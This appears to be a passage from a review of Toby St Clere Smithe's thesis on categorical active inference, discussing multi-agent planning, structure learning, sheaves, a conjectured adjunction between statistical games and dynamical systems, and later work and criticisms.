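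Planning is harder to model for groups of agents. Backward induction can find a policy for several agents, but only as if a single controller were planning for all of them. Real agents have their own beliefs and compute separately. The thesis does not explain how they could agree on a plan, or even come to share a model of their world.

*Structured Active Inference* covers groups of agents arranged in a hierarchy. A manager sends actions and observations to its subordinates and receives their predictions and actions. The manager and its subordinates together count as one agent, which another manager can manage. This generalizes the hierarchical models that active inference already used. The paper doesn't explain how equals with conflicting goals might cooperate, and the connection to reinforcement learning remains to be worked out.

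### Learning the structure of the world

The project began with the cognitive map, but the thesis returns to it only as a topic for future work. In the thesis, a system can learn the numbers in a model, such as the strength of a connection, but the modeller decides which variables exist and how they are connected. An animal exploring a new place has to discover the variables and their connections for itself.

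When a model's structure changes, the system must carry its beliefs over to the new structure. The thesis includes a model of synaptic learning in which synapses and neural activity change on the same timescale, although real synapses change more slowly, and a small version of the problem arises there. A change in the synapses should also shift the activity that represents the system's current belief, but St Clere Smithe leaves the geometry needed for this to future work.

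An animal must also combine partial views. For this, Smithe proposes sheaves, mathematical structures that join local pieces of data into a whole when the pieces agree where they overlap, like overlapping pictures from several cameras. Sheaves can also measure how badly the pieces disagree. There is not yet a thorough treatment of uncertain views, in which each camera supplies a probability distribution instead of a definite picture.

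The brain may represent a place partly by where it expects to be next. A commuter who always turns left outside the station would then have a different map of the same streets from one who always turns right. A theory of such maps needs models that change over time. It should also explain why the brain's navigation circuits take part in abstract problem solving. St Clere Smithe compares proving something to finding a path from the premises to the conclusion.

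In his later abstract, St Clere Smithe describes an agent whose actions change the structure of a model, such as by adding or removing parts. He suggests that the agent might find the structure that best explains its observations by minimizing free energy. He defines precisely what the agent would search through, but he doesn't show that the search would succeed, and he doesn't apply the idea to cognitive maps.

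### Does every system play a statistical game?

The free energy principle describes a given dynamical system as performing inference. The thesis goes the other way, using functors called approximate inference doctrines to turn a statistical model into a dynamical system. St Clere Smithe wants to make the principle's claim precise with a functor that takes any random dynamical system (one driven partly by noise) and returns a statistical game that the system can be seen as playing.

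A thermostat's behaviour might fit many generative models, so if any game would do, an observer could choose whichever one made the behaviour look like inference. Smithe therefore conjectures that the two functors form an adjunction. If the functor from games to systems is the left adjoint, each way of mapping the system built from a game $G$ into a given system $D$ would correspond to exactly one way of mapping $G$ into the game assigned to $D$. This would distinguish the assigned game from the other possible readings of $D$.

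The doctrines in the thesis cover perception with Gaussian noise, so a result about all random dynamical systems would need a much wider class of games. If the adjunction failed, the failure might still show what conditions a successor to the free energy principle has to meet. The four papers from 2023 to 2025 make no progress on this problem.

### Uses and criticisms

The most specific criticism of the thesis comes from its author, in his revisions of copy-composition and statistical games. Hedges's post is a substantial reading of the theory, but Hedges helped to develop it. *An Algebraic Approach to Moralisation and Triangulation of Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025), a paper by other researchers, uses copy-composition for a purpose unrelated to brains, converting one kind of statistical diagram into another. It adapts copy-composition to cases where the outputs of one component and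 the inputs of the next overlap only partly, which St Clere Smithe's version doesn't allow.

St Clere Smithe spoke to active inference researchers in Karl Friston's group in March 2020, before he finished the thesis, and later joined the research lab of VERSES, a company that develops AI based on active inference. His papers since then have been mostly about statistical modelling and artificial agents. They don't address the third shortcoming, so a neuroscientist who derives a predictive coding circuit with the thesis's methods still has to work out how it relates to the firing-rate models.
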